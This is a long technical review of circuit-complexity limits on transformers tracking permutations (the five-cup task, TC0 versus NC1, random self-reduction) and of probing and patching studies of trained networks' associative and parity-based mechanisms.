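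A claim about a trained network should say how many updates one layer is supposed to combine. The readable prefix grows exponentially with depth whether a tree uses blocks of two or blocks of three, but after three layers it covers 8 shuffles with blocks of two and 27 with blocks of three. An experimenter would need to measure the growth rate to tell the two trees apart.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm

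Liu and colleagues' trees use different weights for different lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a looped transformer can recognise any regular language with one set of weights for all lengths n, if it repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then runs nine final layers. This holds even for non-solvable languages, so such a transformer can track five cups through lists of any length.

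Eight layers per round is a lot for a single composition. Only every second position in one round takes part in the next, so much of the block computes a remainder modulo 2 to find those positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for division with remainder takes seven layers. The network also has to erase old results, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector. If the layers may have separate weights, the construction takes 4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers in total.

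For 100 tokens, the formula gives 33 layers, or 65 with the repeated block. Liu and colleagues' more idealised construction uses seven. With 12 layers, the formula guarantees correct answers only for lists of two. A 12-layer network may still handle longer lists, because a construction shows only that a certain number of layers is enough, not that it is necessary. To rule out an algorithm, we have to show that its own steps can't fit in the available layers, as in the sequential case.

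The same formula also gives the maximum string length that a given depth is guaranteed to handle. In their introduction, Merrill and Sabharwal state that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 tokens and 80 layers for up to 440,000. These figures omit the formula's rounding up, which lowers the guaranteed lengths to 64 and 262,144 tokens. Either way, the guaranteed length grows exponentially with depth. In the networks they trained on A5, each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers.

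The argument applies beyond finite automata. If b layers can apply an associative operation to two values, a number of layers proportional to b · log n can combine n values.

Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another, which seems harder than tracking cups. The network first marks every pair of points joined by an edge. In each later round, it marks points i and j as connected if it has already marked i with k and k with j for some point k. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can find. A graph with n points needs 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers and n³ blank padding tokens, so 128 points need 32 layers and about 2.1 million padding tokens. Some attention heads must also read later positions, which standard text-generating models don't allow.

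A transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 when its width grows polynomially with the input length n. Even transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with n cannot solve P-complete problems, unless NC contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of some fixed power of log n. P-complete problems include evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit and recognising a context-free language whose grammar is part of the input.

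## From a bound to a rejected mechanism: premises and objections

Suppose a researcher has taken apart a 12-layer transformer trained on the five-cup task and concludes that it tracks the cups exactly, however long the list. The circuit bound gives the following argument against that conclusion:

1. The model is a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and its numbers have O(log n) bits on lists of length n.
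2. No TC0 circuit family computes the final arrangement for lists of every length.
3. Under the hypothesis, the model computes the final arrangement exactly, for lists of every length, in one forward pass.
4. The hypothesis is therefore false.

The argument is valid. If premises 1 and 3 both held, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would turn the model into a TC0 circuit family for the task, which premise 2 excludes. But each premise is open to objections, some of which change what the argument can reject.

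### Fixed-width numbers and finite contexts

Real models store each number in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this is a tighter limit than one that grows with log n, so the bound covers these models too. If the hardware also rounds after every addition, the bound tightens to AC0, and premise 2 no longer needs an unproved assumption, because AC0 circuits can't compute even the parity of the final arrangement in S5.

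Every arrangement in A5 has the same parity, but *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2013) proved that AC0 circuits fail there as well. The paper's method is meant to protect hardware against attackers who can measure simple functions of the signals on its wires. It encodes a bit as a list of elements of A5 whose product is the identity for 0 and some other fixed element for 1. AC0 circuits can hardly distinguish lists with a given product from random lists, even with a few majority gates added (on the order of log² t for a list of t elements).

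Relying on AC0 for a real model is risky, however. Chiang points out that there are many ways to round, and that the choice can change what a transformer computes. In his proof, the network rounds only the final sum. Real hardware adds numbers in partial sums, which matches neither his proof nor the AC0 result. TC0 is the safer choice for premise 1 because Chiang's bound still holds with polynomially many bits.

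A bigger difficulty is the size of the constants. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number. A lookup table for a single vector would need 2^24,576 rows. A table of answers for every list of 100 shuffles needs only 120^100 rows, or about 2^691. At this length, the circuit from the proof is far larger than one that stores every answer, so we can't infer anything from its existence about how the model works.

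Finite contexts are also a problem for premise 3. GPT-2 has trained position vectors for only 1,024 positions, so "every length" has no meaning for the model as it stands. A hypothesis about its algorithm usually also covers what the network would do with more positions. The bound applies to that extension, provided the weights and the number of layers stay the same. If the researcher restricts the hypothesis to lists that fit in the context, premise 3 is false and the argument doesn't apply.

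### What theorists can prove without the conjecture

An obvious algorithm of logarithmic depth is not enough to establish premise 2, because a task in NC1 may also be in TC0. For the five-cup task, the premise holds if and only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

The best proved lower bounds for threshold circuits concern only the number of wires. Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) found a function that AC0 circuits of depth d + 1 can compute with O(n) wires, but that threshold circuits of depth d can't compute with n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially as d grows. For depths above two, this matches the best known bounds for any explicit function. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) explain in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that such bounds don't constrain transformers because a circuit that simulates one attention layer already takes at least about n² wires. In slides for a talk, Chen,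 Tal and Wang (2026) list as a big open problem whether TC0 contains NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Much stronger bounds exist for monotone threshold circuits, which have no negations or negative weights. In their work on majority trees, Liu and colleagues cite a family of linear-size AND/OR formulas with t levels that monotone threshold circuits of depth t − 1 need exponentially many gates to compute. But trained transformers have negative weights, and general threshold circuits can compute these formulas at much lower depth.

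Chen and colleagues proved an unconditional limit for multi-layer transformers without using circuits. It applies to decoder-only models, in which attention reads only earlier positions. In a small version of their task, the prompt lists the mayor of every city, then the home city of every person, and finally a name. The model must name the mayor of that person's home city, so it has to look up the city first and the mayor second. It can't prepare the answer at the positions in the list of mayors, because attention there can't read the home cities or the name.

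The general task has L tables, which the prompt gives in reverse order of use. Each result, usually together with part of the query, determines where to look in the next table. A decoder with L layers can't solve this task on prompts of length n if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of heads in a layer, d the number of entries in a head's vectors and p the number of bits per entry. With L + 1 layers, the task is easy, and the number of parameters only has to grow like a power of log n.

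The proof treats each part of the prompt as a player in a communication game, with one round per layer. In each round, players later in the prompt send everything they know to earlier players, who reply with at most 2·H·d·p bits for each token the later player holds. The earlier players then forget what they were sent, just as positions in a decoder can't store information about later tokens. The player with the query holds only one token, so it receives little information about the long tables. Chen and colleagues show, round by round, that a large set of different tables produces the same replies. Two of these tables require different answers to some query, but the last position receives the same information for both.

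The theorem applies only to enormously long prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of 64 numbers each, so H·d·p is 24,576 at 32 bits per number. For a two-layer model of the same width, the condition holds only if the prompt has at least 24,576^256 tokens, or about 10^1,124.

The theorem also does not apply to the five cups, because it depends on tables that are too large to pass on, and a permutation of five objects fits into one token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the theorem's method to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the method to bound the width that a decoder needs for a related lookup task. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), earlier work had established a limit on composing two functions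 with large domains, but only for a single layer.

For five cups, the careful conclusion is that the hypothesis is false unless TC0 = NC1. Experiments could also provide evidence about whether the two classes are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training transformers on problems that should separate them. If a model generalised perfectly to harder instances than it had seen, this would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. The evidence would be weak, since any experiment covers only finitely many lengths, and an interpretability researcher who found such a model should look for a shortcut in the data before doubting that the classes differ.

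### A failure at some unknown length

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, the theorem gives no way to calculate the length at which a given model first fails. For example, it doesn't imply that a given model can't track 100 shuffles, because a large enough network can store all the answers for that length.

Besides counting layers, a researcher can apply the theory to one trained model by testing it on lists of different lengths. If the model runs an algorithm that works at every length, its accuracy should stay at 100% as the lists grow. If longer lists require more layers than the model has, its accuracy should fall beyond some length, and that length should be greater for deeper models.

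Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to circuit depth. A model may fail on lists longer than those in its training data because it was never trained on the later positions. Training a separate model at each length avoids this problem. Z60 and A4 × Z5 can serve as controls, although a failure on A4 × Z5 could also mean that training missed the constant-depth solution.

### Turning any list into a random one

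Premise 2 concerns the worst case. A circuit family fails even if it is wrong on only one list at each length, so a model might be right on all but a few contrived lists without contradicting the premise. This possibility is difficult to exclude for many hard problems. Composing permutations is different because any given list can be converted into a random one whose product can be used to recover the original product. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1* (2013) credits this property, called random self-reducibility, to a 1988 paper by Kilian.

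Let g(1), …, g(n) be a list with product y. Choose permutations r(0), …, r(n) at random, and replace each g(i) with

r(i−1)⁻¹ · g(i) · r(i).

When we multiply the new list, every r(i) with i from 1 to n − 1 cancels with its inverse. The product is therefore r(0)⁻¹ · y · r(n), and we can recover y from it by multiplying by r(0) on the left and r(n)⁻¹ on the right.

Take the two shuffles 42315 and 12534, whose product is 32514. Let r(0) = 21345, r(1) = 13245 and r(2) = 12354. Each of these swaps two neighbouring places, so each is its own inverse:

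| i | r(i−1)⁻¹ | g(i) | r(i) | New shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21345 | 42315 | 13245 | 34215 |
| 2 | 13245 | 12534 | 12354 | 14235 |

The new list has the product 23415. Performing 21345 before it and 12354 after it gives 32514, as it should.

For any fixed r(0), each possible new list comes from exactly one choice of r(1), …, r(n), so the new list is equally likely to be any list of length n, whatever the original was. If a solver is right on 90% of random lists, it is right with 90% probability on a disguised version of any list, however contrived. Running it on 15 independently disguised versions and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to about 3 in 100,000.

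Constant-depth threshold circuits can do all of this. Each new shuffle is a lookup on three permutations, the copies of the solver run in parallel, and threshold gates count the votes. With polynomially many copies, the chance of error is so small that a single choice of the random permutations works for every list, and the circuit can contain that choice as a constant. A TC0 solver right on 90% of random lists at every length would therefore yield a TC0 circuit family right on all of them. So the argument also rejects the weaker hypothesis that a model tracks 90% of random lists at every length.

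### The ceiling of a task

How accurate can a constant-depth solver be, then? Jiashu He and colleagues, in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling for circuits of depth at most d and size at most n^s as

max over C of Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)],

where C ranges over such circuits, x is a random input from the task's distribution, r is a string of random bits and y(x) is the correct answer. One has to fix d and s before letting n grow. Otherwise a large enough lookup table would make the ceiling 1 at every length.

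The definition includes random bits because language models often sample their answers. He and colleagues prove that the bound also applies to any procedure that runs a model a constant number of times, such as asking it five times and taking a vote.

The ceilings for products of uniformly random elements, leaving out an error term that vanishes as n grows, are:

| Group | Random guess | Compute the commutative part, guess the rest | Ceiling |
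|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The commutative part is whatever we can learn about the product by counting the elements in the list, ignoring their order. In A4 × Z5, knowing it narrows the product to four possible answers. In S5 it is the parity, and knowing it doubles the accuracy of a random guess. Miles and Viola chose A5 for their encoding to avoid this leak, because in S5 a parity circuit can tell half of all random lists from lists with a given product.

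Majority voting isn't enough to prove the value for A5, because a solver that is right on 3% of random lists beats chance but may still give some wrong answer more often than the right one. He and colleagues use the pattern of errors instead. Each of the solver's estimates equals e·y, where y is the correct product and e is the error. Because r(0) is random, each of the 60 possible errors has a frequency that is the same for every original list, and the circuit can store these frequencies in advance. The circuit runs the solver on many disguised copies, counts how often each answer occurs, and looks for the y that would produce those counts.

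Suppose two different values of y fitted equally well. Then multiplying every error by some element u other than the identity would barely change the error frequencies. The same would hold for every renumbered version of u and for every product of these. Because A5 is a simple group, such products reach all 60 elements, so every error would have a frequency of about 1/60. But the solver beats chance, so the error e is the identity noticeably more often than that. Therefore only one value of y can fit, and the circuit finds it.

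In S5, the products may reach only the 60 even permutations. The errors could then be spread evenly over these and never be odd, as happens in the circuit that computes the parity and guesses.

The proof relies on a stronger assumption than the usual conjecture. Because the circuit contains stored frequencies and a fixed random string, the task must lie outside even non-uniform TC0. He et al. also assume that every TC0 circuit family fails at all sufficiently large lengths, while the conjecture implies failure only at infinitely many lengths. Under the weaker condition, the ceiling of 1/60 holds for infinitely many lengths, which is also how Miles and Viola state their theorem.

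The difference is small in practice. A circuit that works for 1,000 shuffles also works for any shorter list, because we can pad the list with shuffles that change nothing. Solvers that worked at infinitely many lengths would therefore work at all lengths, unless the gaps between those lengths had no polynomial bound.

A ceiling also depends on which inputs are common. He and colleagues consider lists from A5 that almost always contain at most three shuffles that move any cup. A constant-depth circuit can find those shuffles, multiply them and ignore the rest, so the ceiling approaches 1. Tracking every possible list exactly remains as hard as before. Random self-reduction therefore answers the worst-case objection for uniformly random lists, but not for whatever lists occur in ordinary text.

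### When the task is inside TC0

If a task is in TC0, premise 2 fails and the bound does not rule out any mechanism. The bound also does not support the claim that the model runs the constant-depth algorithm that theorists have found. A particular transformer may be too narrow to run that algorithm, training may not find it, or the model may get the same answers from a tree or a table. The signed-rotation method for three cups is a good candidate mechanism, but a researcher still has to test it by probing and patching, as with the tree.

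### Four cases

**Multiplying two elements of S5.** Some interpretability studies train a small network to name the product of two elements of a group. The input length is fixed, so the bound does not constrain explanations of how the network does this. S5 is non-solvable, but that matters only for long products. The network might memorise the multiplication table or multiply matrices that represent the permutations, and both are finite computations of constant depth.

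Composing two permutations of m objects stays in AC0 even as m grows, because a circuit can look up where the first permutation sends each object and where the second sends it from there, for all objects at once. The task becomes hard when the number of permutations being composed grows. Miles and Viola cite a result by Cook and McKenzie that multiplying n permutations of n objects is complete for L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory, which contains NC1.

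Whether the argument rules out a proposed mechanism for composing 100 elements of S5 in 12 layers depends on what the researcher claims. If the method is supposed to be exact for every length, the argument rules it out, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. If the model is only supposed to be exact on lists of 100, the bound doesn't contradict the claim. In that case, 12 layers are enough to combine the permutations in a tree, but not to apply them one per layer.

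Random self-reduction is also useful as an experiment at this length. Suppose a model is right on 90% of random lists but fails on some structured list, such as one shuffle repeated 100 times. The experimenter can disguise that list in several ways and run the model on each version. The most common answer should be correct, which would show that the structured list is no harder as a group product and that the model fails because the list's form is unfamiliar.

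At log precision, the bound rules out no claim about parity, because threshold circuits can count. With a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, it rules out computing parity exactly at every input length, and this requires no unproved assumption. In that setting, He and colleagues show from earlier results on AC0 that accuracy on random bits can be at most barely above 1/2. The conclusion about parity therefore depends on which version of premise 1 is used. A claim about a trained model with 16-bit numbers should specify the input lengths it covers, and measuring the model's accuracy at those lengths is more informative than either theorem.

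**An approximate tracker of chess positions.** *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists analyzing chess moves as a practical ability that depends on state tracking. Suppose a probe can read most of the board from a model trained on human games. Premise 3 is false in this case because the theorem about chess concerns exact boards after arbitrarily long lists of moves, in notation that gives only source and target squares, whereas the claim about the model concerns mostly correct boards after games of ordinary length.

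The ceiling doesn't settle the case either, because nobody knows its value for human games. Random self-reduction can't determine that value, because disguising a game this way would produce sequences of moves that people don't play.

Whether a square is occupied is easy to compute. Except for castling and en passant captures, it depends only on whether the last move naming that square brought a piece there or took one away, and an AC0 circuit can find that move however long the game is. Identifying the piece is harder because it may require tracing the piece back through all its earlier moves, and the hardness proof relies on this difficulty. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy on occupancy and piece identity separately, and test identity on pieces that have moved many times.

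## What probing and patching found in models trained on permutations

Judging by layer count alone, a 12-layer network could track three cups through 100 shuffles with any of three algorithms: a tree, parity followed by a tree, or the constant-depth method of signed rotations. For five cups, only the first two remain possible. Li and colleagues trained networks on both tasks and examined their internal vectors to find out which algorithm the networks had learned.

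The experiments used a million different lists of 100 permutations for both S3 and S5, with 90% for training and 10% for analysis. Most started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict ordinary text. Training made twenty passes through the lists in batches of 128, or about 140,000 updates. Other runs used GPT-2 models, larger Pythia models (some with over 700 million parameters), random starting weights, and up to 12 different orders of the same training data.

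The network makes a prediction at every position, so each list contains 100 graded problems, from one shuffle to 100. This frequent feedback may matter a good deal. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned permutation lists into transcripts of Python sessions that shuffle variables, and found that transformers learned to track the variables only when the transcripts revealed the state frequently, which ordinary text seldom does.

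### A patching score worked out

Applying the shuffles 213, 231, 132 and 231 in order to three cups turns ABC into BCA. If we replace the first shuffle with 123, which moves nothing, the cups end in the order ACB instead.

Let D be the log-probability of BCA minus that of ACB, and suppose that a trained network gives D = 8 on the original list and D = −8 on the altered one. The experimenter now runs the altered list again, but after layer 1 overwrites the vectors at positions 1 and 2 with those from the original run. The patching score, which Li and colleagues call the normalised logit difference, compares the new D with the two old ones:

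| D after patching | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | (8 + 8) / 16 = 1 | the patch fully restores BCA |
| 0 | (0 + 8) / 16 = 0.5 | the network favours neither answer over the other |
| −8 | (−8 + 8) / 16 = 0 | the patch has no effect |

By this point in a tree, position 4 has combined the third and fourth shuffles. It next reads position 2, which holds the product of the first two, so patching positions 1 and 2 should give a score of 1, and patching position 1 alone should give 0.

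A network that computes parity first can produce the middle score. The original list has even parity and the altered one has odd parity. If position 4 already holds "odd", the patch corrects everything except the parity, and the network may favour an arrangement other than BCA or ACB.

### How the first shuffle reaches the answer

In both the three-cup and five-cup tasks, the patching charts fell into two groups. Some networks showed the exponential boundary of the associative algorithm, and others the parity-associative pattern, with its region of partial restoration. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could fall into different groups.

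Li and colleagues then separated the pairs of lists by parity. When both lists ended with the same parity, all networks produced the exponential boundary. When the parities differed, the associative networks still produced it, but the others produced roughly the L shape of a parallel computation. This was because they had determined the parity around layers 3 to 5. Patching after those layers led to answers with the wrong parity, as the hypothesis predicts.

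Prefix patching only traces the influence of the first shuffle. To test the other positions, the experimenters replaced vectors with zeros. In the early layers, deleting the vector at any one position seriously damaged the model's output. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were further apart, and in the last layers no single position was important. The stretch they could delete just before the last position also grew exponentially with depth. Both results fit a tree-shaped computation, in which the last position combines nearby shuffles first and then reads vectors from further back.

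Neither the sequential nor the parallel algorithm explained the whole computation. A 12-layer network has too few layers to process a list of 100 shuffles at one shuffle per layer, but it could have handled the first 13 that way. Li and colleagues found no sign that it did. When they probed three-cup networks on lists of 5 to 100 shuffles, the length the networks could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth instead of by one shuffle per layer.

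### What the probes could read

In both groups, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially through the layers. The parity probe could read parity in the early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer of the associative ones, or not at all. Classifying a network by its probe results always gave the same group as classifying it by its patching charts.

On three cups, the parity-associative networks reached an intermediate stage at about layer 2, where a probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third. Three arrangements share each parity, so this is expected if the vectors held the parity and nothing else about the answer.

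A network can encode the arrangement without making its parity readable by a linear probe, even though the arrangement determines the parity. This is because a linear probe can only separate groups of vectors that lie on different sides of a flat boundary. Suppose the six arrangements sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd ones alternating. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so a linear probe can identify each arrangement, but it can't read the parity because no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones.

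A probe may also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with two-layer transformers and sequences from a random process with four hidden states. It sorted the networks' internal vectors into four clusters and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. When the tokens clearly revealed the hidden state, the estimates were about equally accurate for untrained and trained networks, with errors of 0.120 and 0.114. With less revealing tokens, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. With the least revealing tokens, the estimates were no better than those from random labels.

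The permutation experiments include a partial control. The associative networks received the same lists and could have the same architecture, but the parity probe failed on their early layers, so its success on the other networks can't be due simply to parity being easy to read from the input.

### Heads that attend to odd shuffles

The parity-associative networks contain attention heads that attend almost exclusively to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored every head by the percentage of list lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. These are the three highest scores in one network of each kind:

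| Network | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups, parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
| Three cups, associative | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Five cups, parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| Five cups, associative | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The high-scoring heads are in layers 1 and 2 for three cups and in layers 3 and 4 for five cups. Some cover only part of the list, such as one that responds to odd shuffles near the middle and another that responds to those near the end.

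Attending to the odd permutations is a sensible first step in computing parity, but it isn't enough on its own. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attends only to odd permutations outputs an average, which may not indicate how many there were. The head has to put some weight on another position, or the network has to recover the count in another way. The scores measure only where a head attends, not how removing it would affect the answer.

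In the associative networks, the strongest attention links form a tree with wider gaps in later layers, though some links are redundant and others cross. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, which would make sense because every position has to produce its own answer. The attention patterns agree with the patching results here, although attention patterns can mislead, as Wen and colleagues showed in bracket networks.

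### A prism for three cups

In a parity-associative network tracking three cups, the vectors near the last layer form a triangular prism. The three even arrangements are the corners of one triangular face, and the three odd ones are the corners of the other. The network encodes parity along the length of the prism and the rest of the state around it.

Each long edge of the prism joins one even and one odd arrangement. In one example the pairs are 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, so the two arrangements in each pair differ by a swap of the first two digits. Other networks formed the same shape with different pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that each network may represent S3 using a different choice of one swap and one rotation, which combine to produce all six permutations.

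The picture was less complete with five cups. In a three-dimensional view of one network, the 120 states formed four clusters, again symmetrical with respect to parity. Each cluster corresponded to one position of the digit 1 in the state, except that the fourth and fifth positions shared a cluster. Many different states overlapped in this view, so the network must distinguish them in other dimensions.

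The prism describes the stored values, but the experiments did not find the rule for combining two of them. The representations differ from run to run, and Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

### Half of the constant-depth method

In theory, a network can track three cups without a tree, because the method of signed rotations works at constant depth. The parity-associative networks carried out the first part of that method, finding the parity at every position, but then built up the rest of the state over progressively longer stretches. The associative networks didn't use parity as a separate early step.

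Pythia-160M probably has enough layers and hidden units for Liu and colleagues' construction, but training evidently reached other solutions first. The construction needs four layers, and its counter modulo 3 uses 1,200 hidden units for a list of 100. Pythia-160M has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each, though its architecture doesn't match the construction exactly.

The prism could also encode totals for the signed-rotation method, since three clusters can represent a total modulo 3. A network might therefore compute the signs and add the signed rotations pair by pair in a tree. This would also produce the parity-associative signature, and the experiments don't distinguish it from other ways of combining the clusters. They do show that none of the networks used the shortcut of adding all the signed rotations at once.

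### Lengths, errors and the order of learning

Both kinds of network were almost perfect on lists up to about the training length, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which each network's accuracy dropped below 98%. This length was the same for parity and the full state in associative networks, but longer for parity in parity-associative networks. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer lists than parity-associative networks did.

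The same difference appears early in training. An associative network learns parity and state together and gradually extends both to longer lists. A parity-associative network first learns parity for all 100 positions and only then learns the full state, again starting with shorter lists. It also tends to learn more slowly and finish with a higher loss.

Li and colleagues tried to discourage the use of parity by training five GPT-2 models on lists of 10 shuffles, then 25, 50 and 100. Two models learned the associative mechanism and three the parity-associative one, so the curriculum had no obvious effect. All five had learned both parity and state at 25 shuffles, which made the two mechanisms hard to tell apart from the models' answers. At 50 shuffles, the associative models generalised and the parity-associative ones did not.

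### What tips a network towards parity

Because the error patterns differ early on, Li and colleagues could classify many runs after 10,000 updates, about 7% of the training described above. For three cups, they found that the architecture and the starting weights mattered far more than the size of the model:

| Starting point | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or with random weights | about half of each |
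| Pythia, pretrained on text | mostly associative |
| Pythia, random weights | mostly parity-associative |
| Random weights, then topic-model documents | always associative |
| Random weights, then parity prediction | parity-associative |
| Pretrained Pythia, then parity prediction | parity-associative |

The topic-model documents are strings of 100 permutations, which the network learns to continue without composing the permutations. Each document mixes up to four topics, and each topic makes particular permutations more likely. In one topic, 321 makes up about 85% of the tokens. Documents with a second set of topics had the same effect. Documents of uniformly random permutations did not change the proportions, so the statistical structure of the documents seems to matter, not merely the practice in predicting tokens. It is unclear why this structure favours the associative algorithm.

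Training the network to predict parity before the full task consistently led to the parity-associative mechanism. In this first stage, the network learned to output 1 for an odd final state and 0 for an even one, and it could keep that parity computation when the experimenters switched to the full task. Training an early layer to make parity readable during the full task had the same effect. Networks usually generalised better if that layer also had to preserve the original shuffle.

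These results make it risky to assume that an architecture has a single mechanism. The classification of these runs also relies on how accuracy varies with length, which is weaker evidence than fully probing and patching every network.

### How far a signature goes

A mechanism must produce its signature, so the absence of a diagonal is strong evidence against one shuffle per layer. An exponential boundary doesn't prove that the model uses the associative algorithm, because other computations that gather information from longer and longer stretches would produce it too. Li and colleagues expect the real mechanism to be more complicated than any of their four sketches.

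Another limitation of patching whole vectors is that it may transfer several properties at once, according to *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that repeat their layers. A score of 1 therefore shows that the decisive information passes through the patched positions, but not how the network encodes it. Comparing pairs with equal and unequal parity helps isolate one property.

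Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, ran a stricter test on recurrent networks trained on A5, exchanging only the directions that supposedly encode the state. Partway through training, these networks tracked the positions of two of the five objects but not the other three, so they could distinguish only 20 classes of three arrangements each. In four of the six networks, the average vectors of the 20 classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron in three dimensions. The other two used seven dimensions.

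The experimenters replaced only the components in these few dimensions with those from another list. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions matched the class of the other list, updated by the shuffles that came after the patch. When they instead replaced all the other components, 89.1% to 99.9% of the predictions still matched the original class. This is strong evidence that the networks use the recovered state and carry it forward.

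Two ways of training a linear probe both identified the class accurately, but one could miss these directions and select others with little causal effect. For the three-cup prism, the corresponding test would be to reverse only the parity coordinate and see whether the answer moves to the other end of the same edge.

### Networks that stop at parity

Zhang and Li also trained transformers, most of which never learned to track more than the easy feature, parity, on long lists. The standard model has four layers, 3.2 million parameters, random starting weights and the same general architecture as Pythia. Lists again contained 100 shuffles, with a label at every position. With three cups, the networks soon tracked little more than parity, so they predicted the right arrangement about one time in three. With five cups, they predicted the right arrangement only about one time in sixty, even when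 they had the parity right.

These networks look like parity-associative ones that stopped after the first phase. Zhang and Li's standard runs used about 19 million training lists, similar to the 18 million in Li and colleagues'. Increasing the depth to 12 layers didn't produce exact tracking in three networks trained on five cups. Those networks were still much narrower than Pythia-160M and had no pretraining, and either difference might explain the result.

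Other groups show the same pattern with a different commutative part. In A4, counting divides the 12 elements into three classes of four. A network trained on A4 named the correct class 99.96% of the time and the correct element 24.98% of the time, which is what guessing within the class would give. SL(2,3) has 24 elements in three such classes of eight, and the networks trained on it named the correct element about one time in eight.

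Zhang and Li found that, beyond the first few positions, rearranging the earlier shuffles in a list hardly changed these networks' predictions. They also proved that, as uniformly random lists grow longer, the best accuracy possible from counts alone approaches one divided by the class size. The networks' accuracy was thus close to the best that any method ignoring order could achieve.

A few networks retained more information than the others. One three-layer GPT-2 model, trained only on odd permutations of four cups, sorted the 24 arrangements into six classes that compose like S3. Its accuracy on these classes was nearly 100% up to position 20 and fell to 72% by position 100. The order of composition matters in S3, so counting can't determine these classes. This shows that a network can track a non-commutative feature before it tracks the full state.

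### Boxes instead of cups

Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either tree when they read about changing situations. Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied stories in which objects move between seven boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). In a typical story, the apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1. A watch is added to Box 1, and then the apple is moved there. The model is then asked what Box 1 contains.

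In CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code, probes on the vector at the question's last token predicted the location of each mentioned object correctly less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The model had apparently not kept an up-to-date record of all the boxes.

The models gathered the relevant information in parallel once the question identified the box. They didn't work through the changes to that box layer by layer. If they had, its earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but this didn't happen. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, gave similar results. The models handled removals with a tag that suppressed the removed object's name globally, and this crude method led to predictable errors.

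Tang and colleagues contrast this with the layered composition in Li and colleagues' networks. They suspect that the explicit object names explain the difference, and circuit complexity supports that explanation. In these stories, the last operation that names an object also gives its location, so an AC0 circuit can find the location without composing operations. A model that avoids the tree here might still need one if people in the story exchanged the contents of unnamed packages.

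## What trained models do when the input outgrows their depth

Besides constructing shortcuts in theory, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate finite automata. Networks with far fewer layers than the automaton's state updates learned many of these tasks, with nearly perfect accuracy on new lists like those in training. Their accuracy fell when the lists were longer or had a different mix of symbols.

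The parity counter described earlier shows how this can happen. Its feed-forward step has to recognise every possible number of ones, but a list of 100 random bits contains between 35 and 65 ones more than 99% of the time. Training on random lists therefore doesn't teach the network what to do with 90 ones, even though tracking parity one bit at a time is no harder when there are more ones.

The network may also fail on longer lists because it never trained on the extra positions, so later experiments used the same list lengths for training and testing.

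### Layers needed for longer lists

Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, S4 and Mamba on Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, with a label at every position. For each list length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy on new lists. They counted a list as correct only if every position was right. This criterion is strict because, if errors are independent, getting 90% of 100-element lists right requires being right at about 99.9% of positions.

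On the two non-commutative groups, all three architectures needed more layers as the lists grew. A one-layer recurrent network handled every length tested on all three groups. So did one layer of the researchers' modified S4, in which each token selects its own state-update matrix. A matrix can represent a permutation, so multiplying the state by one matrix per token composes the permutations in order. Ordinary S4 uses the same matrix for every token, so the only matrix products it needs are powers of that matrix, which threshold circuits can compute.

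The circuit bound would lead one to expect the A5 result. But the networks also needed more layers for longer lists on A4 × Z5, whose word problem is in TC0. A growing need for layers is therefore weak evidence that a task lies outside TC0, even when the experimenters train a new network for each length.

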